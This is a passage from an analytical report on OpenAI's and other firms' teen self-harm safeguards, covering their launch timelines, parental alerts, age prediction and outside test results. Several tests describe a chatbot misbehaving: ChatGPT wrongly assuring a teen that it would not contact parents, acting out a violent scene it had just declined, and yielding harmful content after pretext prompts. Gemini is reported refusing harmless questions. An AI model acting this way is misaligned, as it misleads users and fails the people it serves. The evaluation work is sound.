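| Parental controls | 26 August 2025 | Within a month of 2 September; later, by the end of September | 29 September 2025 | 34 days | All users, once a parent and a teenager (13 or over) link accounts |
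| Parental alerts | 2 September 2025 | Within a month | 29 September 2025 | 27 days | Parents with a linked teenager |
| Age prediction | 16 September 2025 | None | 20 January 2026 | 126 days | Users of personal plans outside the EU, with the EU to follow |
| Trusted contact | 26 August 2025, as an idea | None, only an aim to launch what it could in 2025 | 7 May 2026 | 254 days | Adults with personal accounts in most countries |
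| ChatGPT for Teens | 18 August 2026 | None | 18 August 2026 | None | Teenagers on free and paid personal plans worldwide, with Australia due in full by 8 September |

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said only that parental controls would come "soon". A week later, the company's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) promised them within a month, and OpenAI released them three days before that deadline.

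OpenAI had said twice that parents would be able to disable chat history, but its *Introducing parental controls* (2025) does not list that control. Parents could turn off ChatGPT's memory, voice mode and image generation, keep their teenager's chats out of model training, and set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable. An assessor would mark the chat history control as missing at launch and the rest as in place.

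OpenAI also released the alerts on time, but they didn't work quite as it had first described. It had promised to alert parents when "the system detects" acute distress. In the released version, trained staff review the case first, and parents get an alert only if the staff agree that the signs are serious. This spares families some false alarms, but a tester who sends a worrying message and gets no alert can't tell whether the software missed it or a reviewer dismissed it.

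OpenAI has since extended the alerts to cases where it deactivates a linked account over violent threats (OpenAI, *Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, 2026), and in August 2026 it announced alerts about eating disorders.

The launch post didn't mention that the alerts take time to start working. Testing for Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* produced no alerts from more than a dozen newly linked accounts. Afterward, in October 2026, OpenAI said that linking accounts and activating alerts may take hours. It cited security and scale, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). A parent who links an account during an evening crisis may get no alerts until the next day.

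### Age prediction and the missing European date

OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) described a "long-term system" and gave no date, so the release four months later can't count as late. The software estimates whether a user is under 18 from their stated age, the age of the account, the times of day they are active and how they use ChatGPT. An adult it mistakes for a teenager can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking firm.

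OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) contains no accuracy figures. Complaints won't show how accurate the software is, because adults who lose features will object, but a 15-year-old whom the software mistakes for an adult probably won't.

OpenAI said in that January post that the EU would get age prediction "in the coming weeks". Thirteen weeks later, on 21 April, it met European online safety organisations. According to Better Internet for Kids' notes, *Meeting with OpenAI*, accounts of uncertain age were not yet defaulting to teen settings in the EU but would do so "soon". The notes don't make clear whether Europe lacked only that default or age prediction altogether. Either way, OpenAI had promised in September 2025 to take "the safer route" when unsure of someone's age, and it wasn't yet doing so for Europeans. An assessor should give the EU its own row and mark the teen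 default as not in place in April 2026.

### When "considering" becomes a promise

The measured delay for the trusted-contact feature depends heavily on the starting date used. In August 2025, OpenAI was "considering" letting adults choose someone for ChatGPT to contact in severe cases. On 2 September it listed trusted contacts among four areas of work and promised a "focused effort to launch as many of these improvements as possible this year". That was a weaker commitment than the end-of-year promise Axios reported at the time.

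The feature came 127 days after the end of 2025, but it would be unfair to call this a missed deadline, because OpenAI never said which improvements would be ready by then. OpenAI first said it would introduce the feature "soon" in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published on 27 February, and released it 69 days later. The 69 days are a fair measure of OpenAI's follow-through, while the 254 days in the table measure how long users waited for something OpenAI had already thought of.

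The feature OpenAI announced in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) was narrower than the original idea. An adult can name one person, who has a week to accept, and the feature stays inactive until they do. According to OpenAI's help page, it isn't available in shared workspaces for businesses and schools. OpenAI had also been exploring letting teenagers choose an emergency contact with their parents' oversight, but the released feature is for adults only, so alerts about teenagers still go to the linked parent.

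In August 2025, OpenAI also said it was exploring a network of licensed therapists whom people could reach through ChatGPT. Its February and May 2026 posts don't mention the network. This doesn't break a promise, because OpenAI hadn't committed to building it, but an assessor should keep a list of such ideas.

### What was new in ChatGPT for Teens

Much of ChatGPT for Teens already existed when it launched in August 2026. OpenAI had promised an automatic under-18 experience in September 2025 and had started placing users in one in January 2026. An assessor who treated the August launch as the fulfilment of that promise would record a wait of 336 days, even though users had already had the main part for seven months. Counting age prediction and ChatGPT for Teens as two kept promises would credit OpenAI twice for the same content limits.

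OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes several additions, including the eating-disorder alerts, reminders not to upload sensitive images, and rules against ChatGPT using romantic language or implying that it has feelings. Much of the rest is about homework. MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) gives the worldwide rollout date and the later date for Australia.

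The protections can also end automatically. When ChatGPT identifies an account holder as 18 or older, the account may leave the teen version and lose its link to a parent, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens*. This makes sense when the user has turned 18, but if the software can mistake a minor for an adult, a 16-year-old could lose the content limits and the alerts together. Anyone checking whether the safeguards last should therefore recheck the same test accounts after a few months.

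### Character.AI, Meta, Google and Anthropic

Character.AI restricted access by introducing age checks and limits on under-18s after Australia's October 2025 notice. A tester can easily check that these measures are in place by opening an account with a teenager's date of birth. To find out whether they work, the tester also needs to see what happens when a teenager enters an adult's date of birth.

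In 2025, Meta blocked its chatbots from discussing self-harm with teenagers. It announced its parental alert in July 2026, about ten months after OpenAI released one. To measure the delay between announcement and release, an assessor would need the date when parents in a particular country could first turn on Meta's alert.

Google and Anthropic are harder to put on a timeline because their known measures, Gemini's redirect to crisis resources and Claude's crisis banner, are already in use rather than promised for later. For Gemini, the question is whether teenagers' accounts get the same treatment as adults' or something stricter. Anthropic admits only adults, so it has no parental alert to track, but a teenager who lies about their age can use Claude with no parent linked to the account.

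### From a message to an alert

OpenAI has described its process in more detail than most companies. The table below combines its accounts of the parental alert and the trusted contact.

| Step | What happens | What OpenAI decides | Figures missing from its posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Software looks for signs that the user may harm themselves | How serious the signs must be | How many people at risk it misses, and how many flags are wrong |
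| Reply | ChatGPT refuses to give instructions, responds supportively and offers a helpline | What a good reply is | How often people at risk get a bad reply in ordinary use |
| Review | A small trained team looks at the case | What counts as "acute distress" or a "serious safety concern" | How many reviewers and cases there are, and how many cases reviewers dismiss |
| Alert | The parent or contact gets an email, text or app notification | Whether to send it and how much to reveal | How many alerts go out, how many are false, and how long they take |
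| Emergency | OpenAI may involve the police if it can't reach a teenager's parent | Whether the danger is imminent | How often this happens |

The model itself handles most of the reply step. Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to refuse to give self-harm instructions and to steer people towards help, such as Samaritans in Britain. Separate programs called classifiers sort text into categories and block answers that break the rules, with stricter settings for minors. OpenAI can also pass a sensitive conversation to a reasoning model, which takes longer to answer and follows safety rules more consistently in the company's tests.

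OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that two of these parts can fail. The classifiers sometimes underestimate how serious a message is and let a bad answer through. The model's training can also weaken over a long conversation, so ChatGPT may offer a hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer it should have refused. In 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", meant to help with risks that become clear only over time. It reported that everyday answers stayed about the same when it used the summaries. That is reassuring about side effects, but it doesn't show how many more people in danger the system finds.

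Before the review, ChatGPT tells adult users that it may notify their trusted contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person themselves. If notified, the contact learns that self-harm came up in a worrying way but doesn't receive a chat transcript. Parents can't read their teenager's chats either.

OpenAI has changed its position on referring self-harm cases to the police. In August 2025 it said it was not doing so, out of respect for privacy. Three weeks later it said it might refer a teenager's case if it couldn't reach a parent, and at the end of September it was still working out under what circumstances it would. Its launch posts for age prediction and ChatGPT for Teens don't mention police referrals.

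### Why the error rates matter

People at risk are a tiny share of users, so even a good detector produces many false alarms. This hypothetical example applies two detectors to a million teenagers with linked accounts. It assumes that 0.15% are at risk in a given week, which is OpenAI's estimate for users of all ages. The other rates are invented.

| In one week | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
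|---|---|---|
| Teenagers at risk | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| At risk and flagged | 1,350 (90%) | 900 (60%) |
| At risk and missed | 150 | 600 |
| Not at risk but flagged | 9,985 (1%) | about 1,000 (0.1%) |
| Share of flags that are right | 12% | 47% |

The strict detector would look better to parents, since nearly half of its flags are right, but it misses four times as many teenagers in danger. OpenAI says it would rather raise some false alarms than stay silent, which suggests that it favors a more sensitive detector. The human reviewers could then undo that choice by dismissing too many cases. Outsiders can't tell whether this happens without the error rates for both the detector and the reviewers.

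Speed is just as hard to judge. OpenAI "strives" to review trusted-contact cases in under one hour, but this is a goal, not a result, and it covers only the review. What matters to a family is the total time from the worrying message to when someone sees the alert.

Alerts also reach only parents who have linked their account to their teenager's. In February 2026, OpenAI called families' engagement with parental controls "encouraging" but gave no number. If only 5% of teenage users had linked accounts, even a perfect alert system would not cover the other 95%.

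### What OpenAI reported in October 2025

OpenAI published its main figures on suicide and self-harm in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

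ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. If the first percentage still applied, that would be at least 1.35 million people a week. OpenAI warns that the estimate could change materially as its methods improve. It also accepts some false positives to find more of the real cases, so some people in that total may not have been at risk.

The same post reports how well an improved version of GPT-5 responds. OpenAI had deployed that version on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025).

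| Result on self-harm and suicide | Compared with | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|
| 65% fewer replies that fall short of OpenAI's rules, in real use | The period before the new model and other safeguards | OpenAI, by its own estimate |
| 91% of replies follow the rules, in over 1,000 hard conversations | 77% for the previous GPT-5 | OpenAI's automated tests |
| 52% fewer undesired answers, in a review of 630 responses | GPT-4o, an older model | Clinicians from OpenAI's own network |
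| Over 95% reliability in long, hard conversations | No earlier figure given | OpenAI, by its own estimate |

OpenAI or people working with it graded every result, using definitions of good behaviour that OpenAI wrote with expert advice. The clinicians were the most independent graders, and their professional judgement has some value. But some members of their network also wrote model answers for OpenAI, and the clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Experts disagree about what a chatbot should say to a suicidal person, so the differing ratings aren't necessarily due to carelessness, but they do make "undesired" a less reliable category than the 52% figure suggests.

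OpenAI's post doesn't give the starting rate for the 65% reduction, so bad replies could have fallen from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. The 91% figure doesn't provide that rate either, because OpenAI picked the test conversations for being difficult. For the same reason, multiplying the remaining 9% by the number of people at risk would greatly exaggerate how many get a bad answer.

The choice of conversations may also make the new model look better than it is. OpenAI explained in the addendum that it built the tests around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. A different model will usually do better on its predecessor's mistakes, even if it makes just as many new ones elsewhere. This could explain some of the rise from 77% to 91%, although the clinicians' results and the estimate from real use also suggest an improvement.

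Since August 2026, OpenAI has also included tests of how its models respond to under-18s in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The tests cover self-harm and eating disorders, among other subjects. They are useful because their results can be compared from one model to the next, but OpenAI still sets the questions.

### The first report on teenagers

On 7 October 2026, fifty days after it launched ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. According to Geo News, teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours straight. OpenAI produced these figures from its own data.

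An average reveals little about the people crisis features are meant to help. A teenager in distress may be one of the 2%, or may send a single message about suicide in a five-minute chat. OpenAI's earlier statistic has the same weakness. OpenAI reported that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning or other practical tasks in a given week, but those teenagers can also ask about self-harm in the same week.

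The report also offers evidence that break reminders work. In nearly half of the teenagers' conversations where one appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. But many of those conversations would have ended by then anyway. If 40% of equally long chats without a reminder also stopped within five minutes, the reminder would account for less than ten percentage points. OpenAI could help show the reminders' effect by publishing the figure for similar chats from before July 2026, when it made the reminders more frequent.

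## Testing self-harm safeguards

The most detailed outside test of self-harm safeguards so far covers ChatGPT for Teens. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, published it on 7 October 2026 through its Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until the safeguards improve.

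### Before and after the launch

The institute had tested ChatGPT from 13 July to 17 August, and it ran the same prompts again after the launch, from 25 August to 28 September. It ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half in each period. The first round used paid accounts for 13-year-olds linked to a parent and for 17-year-olds with no parent linked. The second added free accounts, ages between 13 and 17, and a few accounts registered to 19-year-olds.

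The mental health part had 390 different prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that the reply to 201 of them should include a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific kind of professional or a general medical service. The table shows how ChatGPT replied to those 201 on linked accounts for 13-year-olds, according to the institute's full report.

| What the reply did | Before launch | After launch |
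|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged telling a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as advice to call 911 | 88% | 78% |

The institute's summary highlighted that ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the referrals it should have made. This share, the remainder from the fourth row, was 26%, up from 23% before the launch. The difference is about six replies out of 201, which could easily be chance. Hotline referrals fell by about 20 replies, which is harder to attribute to chance. A simple comparison gives a range of 1 to 19 percentage points for the true drop.

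A ChatGPT reply could count as a "miss" here and still offer the teenager some help. Advice to tell a parent didn't count as a resource, so a reply that urged a girl to talk to her mother but named no professional was a miss.

Results also differed widely by subject, which the averages don't show. The share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. On suicide and self-harm, 88% of replies offered some resource in both rounds. The institute requires 95% on its most severe harms, and ChatGPT fell short on suicide and self-harm, on eating disorders, and on psychosis and mania.

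Several advertised protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual and romantic role play, and it generally gave no instructions for suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. The clinicians judged much of what it wrote in crisis conversations sound, and better in some areas than in the summer.

Other safeguards failed. ChatGPT still talked about its preferences and feelings, which OpenAI had said it would not do with teenagers. It said it would not act out a violent scene, then did. When a tester described signs of psychosis and then claimed to be joking, ChatGPT removed the disclosure from its memory on request. Break reminders appeared only twice in nearly 2,000 prompts, and not at all in three-hour sessions spread over several chats. A teenager could get around a parent's Quiet Hours by changing the device's time zone.

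The replies got worse in two other ways. Before the launch, nearly every reply to the 201 crisis prompts contained a question, usually one that checked whether the teenager was safe. Afterwards, only 13% contained a question. Replies also became about half as long but harder to read, going from an eighth-grade level to nearly tenth-grade on matched prompts.

The institute admits that it can't be sure the teen version caused any of this, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September. An assessor can therefore say that hotline referrals fell after the launch, which matters to teenagers using the product whatever the cause, but not that ChatGPT for Teens made them fall.

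The overall rating is less informative than these results because a product could improve a great deal and still be rated "unacceptable" again. Under the rules in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, a severe harm earns that rating even if it is only "infrequent". Common Sense Media had already rated ChatGPT "unacceptable" for mental health support in November 2025.

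### The parental alerts

In a separate test of the alerts, the institute opened more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent's account before starting. Testers played four invented teenagers, one suicidal, one self-harming and two with eating disorders. Each character had conversations lasting under five minutes, 15 minutes, 30 minutes and 45 minutes, and two also had hour-long conversations. Every conversation included explicit disclosures, but no alerts arrived.

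Alerts did arrive on two accounts that the institute used for its longer tests.

| | Account tested before launch | Account tested after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that called for a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | Three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message | Within an hour of the tests on that subject |

Neither of the later alerts to the parent indicated when the conversation took place, and no further alert followed either one, although the testers kept raising the same subjects.

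The institute concluded that alerts depend on how sensitive conversations build up over time, not on how serious a single message is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for months and then mentions suicide for the first time may get no more protection than a new user.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The accounts that produced alerts had more history than those that didn't, but they had also been linked to a parent for longer and were paid rather than free. Any of these differences could explain the result. The dates also cast doubt on the conclusion. The second account's suicide alert came from a test on 28 August, three days after the post-launch tests began, so unless testers had used that account earlier, it had days of history rather than weeks.

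OpenAI announced its eating-disorder alerts on 18 August but didn't switch them on until 10 September, so any eating-disorder run before then could not have triggered one. The institute doesn't date the individual runs, though one of its screenshots from a free, linked account is from 17 September.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI said that it welcomes "rigorous independent evaluation" but that the tests do not accurately reflect how its safeguards work in practice. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) contains OpenAI's most detailed answers.

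| Finding | OpenAI's answer | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts from new linked accounts | Much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours | The time at which each test account became active |
| Accounts registered to adults never moved to the teen version | Age prediction uses several signals and can take up to two weeks, with weaker extra protections in the meantime | A test that lasts longer than two weeks |
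| Missed crisis referrals | Its own larger-scale data show more hotline resources displayed to under-18s during the period | The share of conversations needing a hotline that got one |
| Teenagers can leave Study Mode during the hours a parent sets | This is deliberate, after advice from education experts and teenagers | The wording of the original promise |

The first objection, a serious one, is that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. OpenAI told the institute this after seeing a draft, then added it to its help pages. The institute checked and found that some of its accounts had been linked for less time and some for longer. Its director, Tom Siegel, told NPR (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026) that several had passed the activation period "and still provided no notifications".

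OpenAI has not been consistent about how sure it is that the testing ended too early. According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), it said most of the testing "may have" ended before activation was complete, but its spokesman Eric Porterfield told NPR flatly that the researchers "didn't wait long enough". If the institute shared its account names, OpenAI could settle most of the dispute by looking up and publishing when each one became active, whether its software flagged the conversations and whether a reviewer dismissed them.

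OpenAI's point about age prediction is also reasonable. The institute ran about 1,000 prompts on its adult accounts over seven days, and OpenAI says age prediction may need twice that long. But OpenAI had announced that it would automatically place people who "state their age is between 13 and 17" in the teen version. Testers stated in chat that they were 13, and ChatGPT acknowledged it. OpenAI presumably meant the age given at sign-up, but few parents would understand that from the announcement.

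The hotline data are the weakest part of the reply. The number of hotlines displayed could rise because more teenagers used ChatGPT when the school year started, even if ChatGPT failed to show one in a larger share of the conversations that needed it.

The institute has a financial tie to OpenAI. ABC News pointed out that Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates. The funding does not seem to have softened the verdict in this case, and the institute says funders have no control over what it publishes.

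### How much can zero alerts prove?

Zero alerts in a small test doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If each conversation has the same chance *p* of producing an alert, and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that still fits the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 12 conversations, that gives 22%. The institute says only that it used "more than a dozen" accounts, but four characters at four conversation lengths makes 16 runs, and two hour-long runs bring the total to 18.

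| Number of independent runs | Highest alert rate that fits zero alerts |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 13, the fewest that "more than a dozen" allows | 21% |
| 18, the number the design implies | 15% |
| 6, if only six accounts had been linked long enough | 39% |
| 4, if each character counts only once | 53% |

The most important missing figure is the number of accounts linked for more than three hours. The table's figure of six is invented, because the institute has said only "some" and "several". The institute could publish the exact count, and how long each account was linked, without revealing anything private.

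The runs weren't fully independent either. Testers reused four characters, so if the detector failed to recognise one of them, it probably failed in every run with that character. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per character and ρ is the correlation between those runs' results, from 0 to 1. With 18 runs, an average of 4.5 per character and a ρ of 0.5, the test is equivalent to about 6.5 independent runs, and the upper limit rises to 37%.

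A worse problem would be a rule that blocks alerts for all new accounts. The 18 runs would then repeat a single observation, that new accounts get no alerts, and would provide no evidence about older ones. The formula also assumes that a five-minute chat is as likely to trigger an alert as an hour-long one, which is doubtful. Only two runs lasted an hour, and zero alerts in two runs is compatible with an alert rate as high as 78%.

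Even so, a small test can rule out a system that nearly always works. If alerts reached parents nine times in ten, four independent failures in a row would happen once in 10,000 tests. As long as a handful of the accounts were active, parents of new users shouldn't rely on the alerts. The results don't show that alerts never work on new accounts.

### Choices that change the result

Nobody can ethically put a real teenager in a crisis to see how a chatbot responds, so testers write the messages themselves. The institute bases some of its prompts on real conversations between children to make them more realistic. Adults playing a suicidal teenager may still write too clearly because they want the detector to notice, whereas a real teenager may hint, joke or change the subject. A detector that misses explicit messages will probably miss hints too, so this makes the failures the institute finds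 more convincing and the successes less so.

**New or long-used accounts.** New accounts are easy to create, and testers can compare them because they all start the same way, but they don't resemble the account of a teenager who has used ChatGPT for a year. A better design would use some accounts for ordinary homework questions for several months, then send the first crisis message on a date fixed in advance. It would use equal numbers of free and paid accounts and link them all at least a day early.

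Single messages are easy to repeat, so researchers can use them to measure how consistent a chatbot is. In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (*Psychiatric Services*, 2025), McBain and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Thirteen clinical experts sorted 30 questions about suicide into five levels of risk, and the researchers put each question to each chatbot 100 times, for 9,000 replies. They recorded whether the chatbot answered directly or did something else, such as declining or suggesting a hotline.

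ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini never directly answered a question in the highest-risk group, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those in the lowest. The problem was at the levels in between, such as the second-highest, where ChatGPT answered directly 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. Gemini was more cautious, but it also often refused harmless factual questions about suicide. The models date from 2024, so these rates don't describe current products, but the method is worth repeating because it tests whether a chatbot can distinguish between levels of risk.

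A short test can't show what happens after an hour of conversation, when OpenAI has said its safeguards weaken. In *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025), Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski partly addressed this by sending 29 chatbots a series of messages showing steadily rising risk, based on a scale that clinicians use. None met their full standard for an adequate response. Fifteen met a looser standard and 14 were inadequate, often because they gave no emergency contact details. Many of these were small mental health apps, so the overall result can't be used to judge the largest companies. OpenAI said in February 2026 that it had begun to simulate extended conversations in its evaluations.

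Judging whether a reply would help a suicidal person takes clinical training, and clinicians often disagree. At least three experts reviewed the quality of ChatGPT's answers to each of the institute's prompts, but the institute did not calculate how often they agreed, so readers can't tell how much the quality scores depend on who gave them. The hotline counts are more reliable because even a volunteer can check whether a reply contains a phone number.

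Reporters can also misread what the judges counted. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* says OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT fails to direct people to crisis resources 9% of the time. In OpenAI's own tests on hard conversations, 91% of replies followed the rules. The other 9% includes replies that broke any of the rules, not just those that left out crisis resources.

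A convincing script should set off the same software as a real crisis, because the reply and the first automated check depend on text and account data. But a human reviewer might recognise it as a script, particularly if several new accounts in the same area raise similar crises within a few days. All the institute's accounts were in the San Francisco Bay Area. There is no evidence that reviewers dismissed these cases as tests, but only OpenAI can rule it out.

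### Harmful answers on request

*Fake Friend* (2025), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), tested how easily a determined teenager could get harmful material from ChatGPT. Researchers wrote 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse, and sent each one to ChatGPT's model 20 times. Of the 1,200 replies, 53% contained harmful content. The researchers also posed as 13-year-olds in conversations and found they could often get past a refusal by claiming the information was for a presentation or a friend.

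That October the CCDH reported in *The Illusion of AI Safety* that, on 120 prompts each, GPT-5 gave harmful replies 53% of the time and the older GPT-4o 43%. With so few prompts the gap could be chance, but it isn't evidence that GPT-5 was an improvement. OpenAI replied that the tests predated its early October update and used the API, which lacks some of ChatGPT's safeguards.

The objection about the API is fair, as it was for the election tests. The CCDH also wrote its prompts to draw out harmful answers, so 53% isn't the rate at which teenagers get them in everyday use. The tests do show that a teenager who kept trying could get harmful answers in 2025, when OpenAI was already training its models to refuse.

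The Family Online Safety Institute, another American nonprofit, tested OpenAI's parental controls instead of its model. In *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls*, Zhu used a simulated teenager's account and found weaknesses in age checks, delays before controls took effect, exposure to risky content, and purchases inside the chat. A test with one account can show that a gap exists but not how common it is. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* dates the evaluation to November 2025 and points out that it doesn't show how the current product performs. Still, outsiders had told OpenAI about delays in its controls 11 months before the company cited such a delay in its own defence.

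### Where safeguards have improved

Chatbots have improved most clearly at refusing explicit requests. In November 2025, Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reported that companies had improved their handling of explicit suicide and self-harm content. Its testers used teen accounts, where available, on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The report also found failures on anxiety, depression, eating disorders, mania and psychosis, conditions that Common Sense Media estimates affect about a fifth of young people.

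In autumn 2026, the institute's clinicians praised several of ChatGPT's answers about eating disorders, although none of its replies on the subject named a hotline. ChatGPT generally gave no harmful instructions, which is encouraging compared with the CCDH's results a year earlier. The size of the improvement is unknown because the two groups used different prompts, and one tested the API while the other tested teen accounts.

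The alerts may also have become faster, though four alerts are far too few to establish a trend. The two before the launch took three hours and three days, and the two afterwards arrived within an hour. For comparison, some mental health apps made for teenagers reached a parent by phone within 15 minutes when the institute tested them with similar disclosures. Those apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT, which makes human review easier.

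ChatGPT is still weak at noticing danger that a teenager doesn't state directly, and at getting someone else involved. A tester who only checks whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests will miss both weaknesses.

### Missed alerts, false alarms and privacy

None of these tests measured false alerts to parents. Every conversation in the institute's alert test contained a crisis, so a system that alerted parents about everything would have scored perfectly. A complete test would also count the alerts sent when teenagers write a gloomy short story, research suicide for a class or mourn a grandparent.

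ChatGPT seems to overreact at times as well as underreact. The psychiatrists judged that none of 30 prompts about ADHD needed a crisis resource, but ChatGPT offered one in response to 27 of them. An unnecessary hotline number is a small nuisance, though a teenager who sees one every day may stop reading it. An unnecessary alert is more harmful because it can frighten a family, expose something private, and lead the teenager to take the next problem to a chatbot with no alerts.

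How sensitive a detector should be depends on how much worse a missed crisis is than a false alarm. In the earlier example of a million linked teenagers, the sensitive detector caught 450 more at-risk teenagers each week than the strict one but raised nearly 9,000 more false alarms, or about 20 for each extra teenager found. Choosing it makes sense only if missing a teenager in danger is more than 20 times as bad as falsely alarming a family. Many parents would say it is far worse than that, since a missed case can end in death.

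Even a correct alert could harm a child who is in danger at home, such as one of the institute's invented teenagers, who lived with an abusive father. OpenAI sends its alerts to the linked parent, so a safer system might let reviewers choose a different adult or contact a child protection service. That would require more staff and more information about the family, which would reduce the family's privacy.

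OpenAI has tried to limit false alarms by keeping the alerts narrow. When it extended them to violent activity in July 2026, it wrote that they were not meant to cover fiction, gaming, news, general anger or abstract questions. It also protects privacy by not showing parents the chats. A linked teenager can disconnect at any time, and OpenAI then notifies the parent. These choices are reasonable, but each makes it easier to miss someone, such as a teenager who presents a real plan as fiction.

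Some improvements would reduce teenagers' privacy only a little. Adding the time of the conversation to an alert would help a parent decide how urgently to act without revealing what the teenager wrote. ChatGPT could also tell teenagers accurately who may find out about a conversation. On one linked account with notifications switched on, it assured a tester that it would not contact parents. A teenager who relied on that assurance would have good reason to feel deceived if a parent then received an alert.

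Shortly after the August launch, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* listed among the unknowns how long alerts take and how often the system fails to send them. The institute's test later gave a rough answer for a few accounts. OpenAI has the records to answer these questions across all accounts, though it would have to estimate the number of missed alerts by having clinicians review a sample of conversations its software didn't flag.

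## Counting how often pledges are kept

Estimates of how often companies keep these pledges vary widely. Assessors who relied on companies' own accounts gave them full credit for 38% to 53% of the promises in broad sets. When outsiders tested products, the share that did what the company had announced ranged from zero to about three-quarters.

| Harm | Assessment | Unit counted | Who supplied the evidence | In place or working | Rate |
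|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety in general | Wang and colleagues | 480 pairs of a company and a promise | Companies | In place | 53% |
| Child safety | The same study, "protect children" only | 16 companies | Companies | In place | 69% |
| Child safety | Thorn's annual report | 27 pairs of a company and a principle that applied to it | Companies | In place | At most 41% |
| Child safety | Fairplay's Instagram test | 47 safety tools | Testers | Working | 17% to 36% |
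| Child safety | The audit of four platforms | 86 features | Testers | Working | 41% |
| Elections | Brennan Center | 196 pairs of a company and a commitment | Companies | In place | 38%, and another 30% in part |
| Elections | Proof News | Safeguards announced for 4 chatbots | Testers | Working | 50% |
| Elections and other subjects | Indicator | 516 AI-made posts | Testers | Working | About 30% labelled |
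| Self-harm | OpenAI's launch dates | 2 features with firm deadlines | OpenAI | In place | 100% |
| Self-harm | OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 | Over 1,000 hard conversations | OpenAI | Working | 91% |
| Self-harm | Youth AI Safety Institute, crisis replies | 201 prompts | Testers | Working | 74% |
| Self-harm | The same test, parental alerts | More than a dozen new accounts | Testers | Working | 0% |

The table leaves out tests of how accurately chatbots answer voters, because OpenAI and Anthropic had promised links to voting information, not correct answers.

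### Why the rates can't be averaged

The simple average of the twelve rates is 50%, using the lower figure for Instagram. It falls to 41% without the two rows in which OpenAI supplied the evidence about itself. Both averages combine different companies, pledges and harms, so neither is the rate for any one of them.

The biggest obstacle is deciding what to count. Wang and colleagues would count a promise to alert parents once per company, while a tester who opens a dozen accounts can record the same promise failing a dozen times. The choice of unit matters even within one test, as the Youth AI Safety Institute's figures of 74% and 0% show. Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) reports that ChatGPT failed on three of the five severe harms that the institute treats as red lines, which would be a pass rate of 40%. Headline writers had the same problem,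 with NPR writing that "most" of the safeguards don't work and ABC News that "some" don't.

The two kinds of rate can be multiplied only if both were measured for the same items. The finding that 53% of promises have a documented measure covers promises to the White House, while the finding that 41% of features work covers teen safety features on social media. Their product, about 22%, therefore does not measure how often companies keep their promises.

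The rows also overlap, with OpenAI appearing in eight of the twelve and Meta in at least six. All four self-harm rates concern OpenAI, so they can't be used to describe the industry.

### When a company doesn't disclose what it did

Every rate based on company accounts depends on how the assessor treats silence. Take an invented chatbot company that has made ten promises.

| Finding | Promises | Number |
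|---|---|---|
| Disclosed, and passed a test | Show a helpline number; link to official voting information; refuse fake pictures of candidates; attach metadata to generated pictures | 4 |
| Disclosed, but failed a test | Alert parents; remind teenagers to take breaks | 2 |
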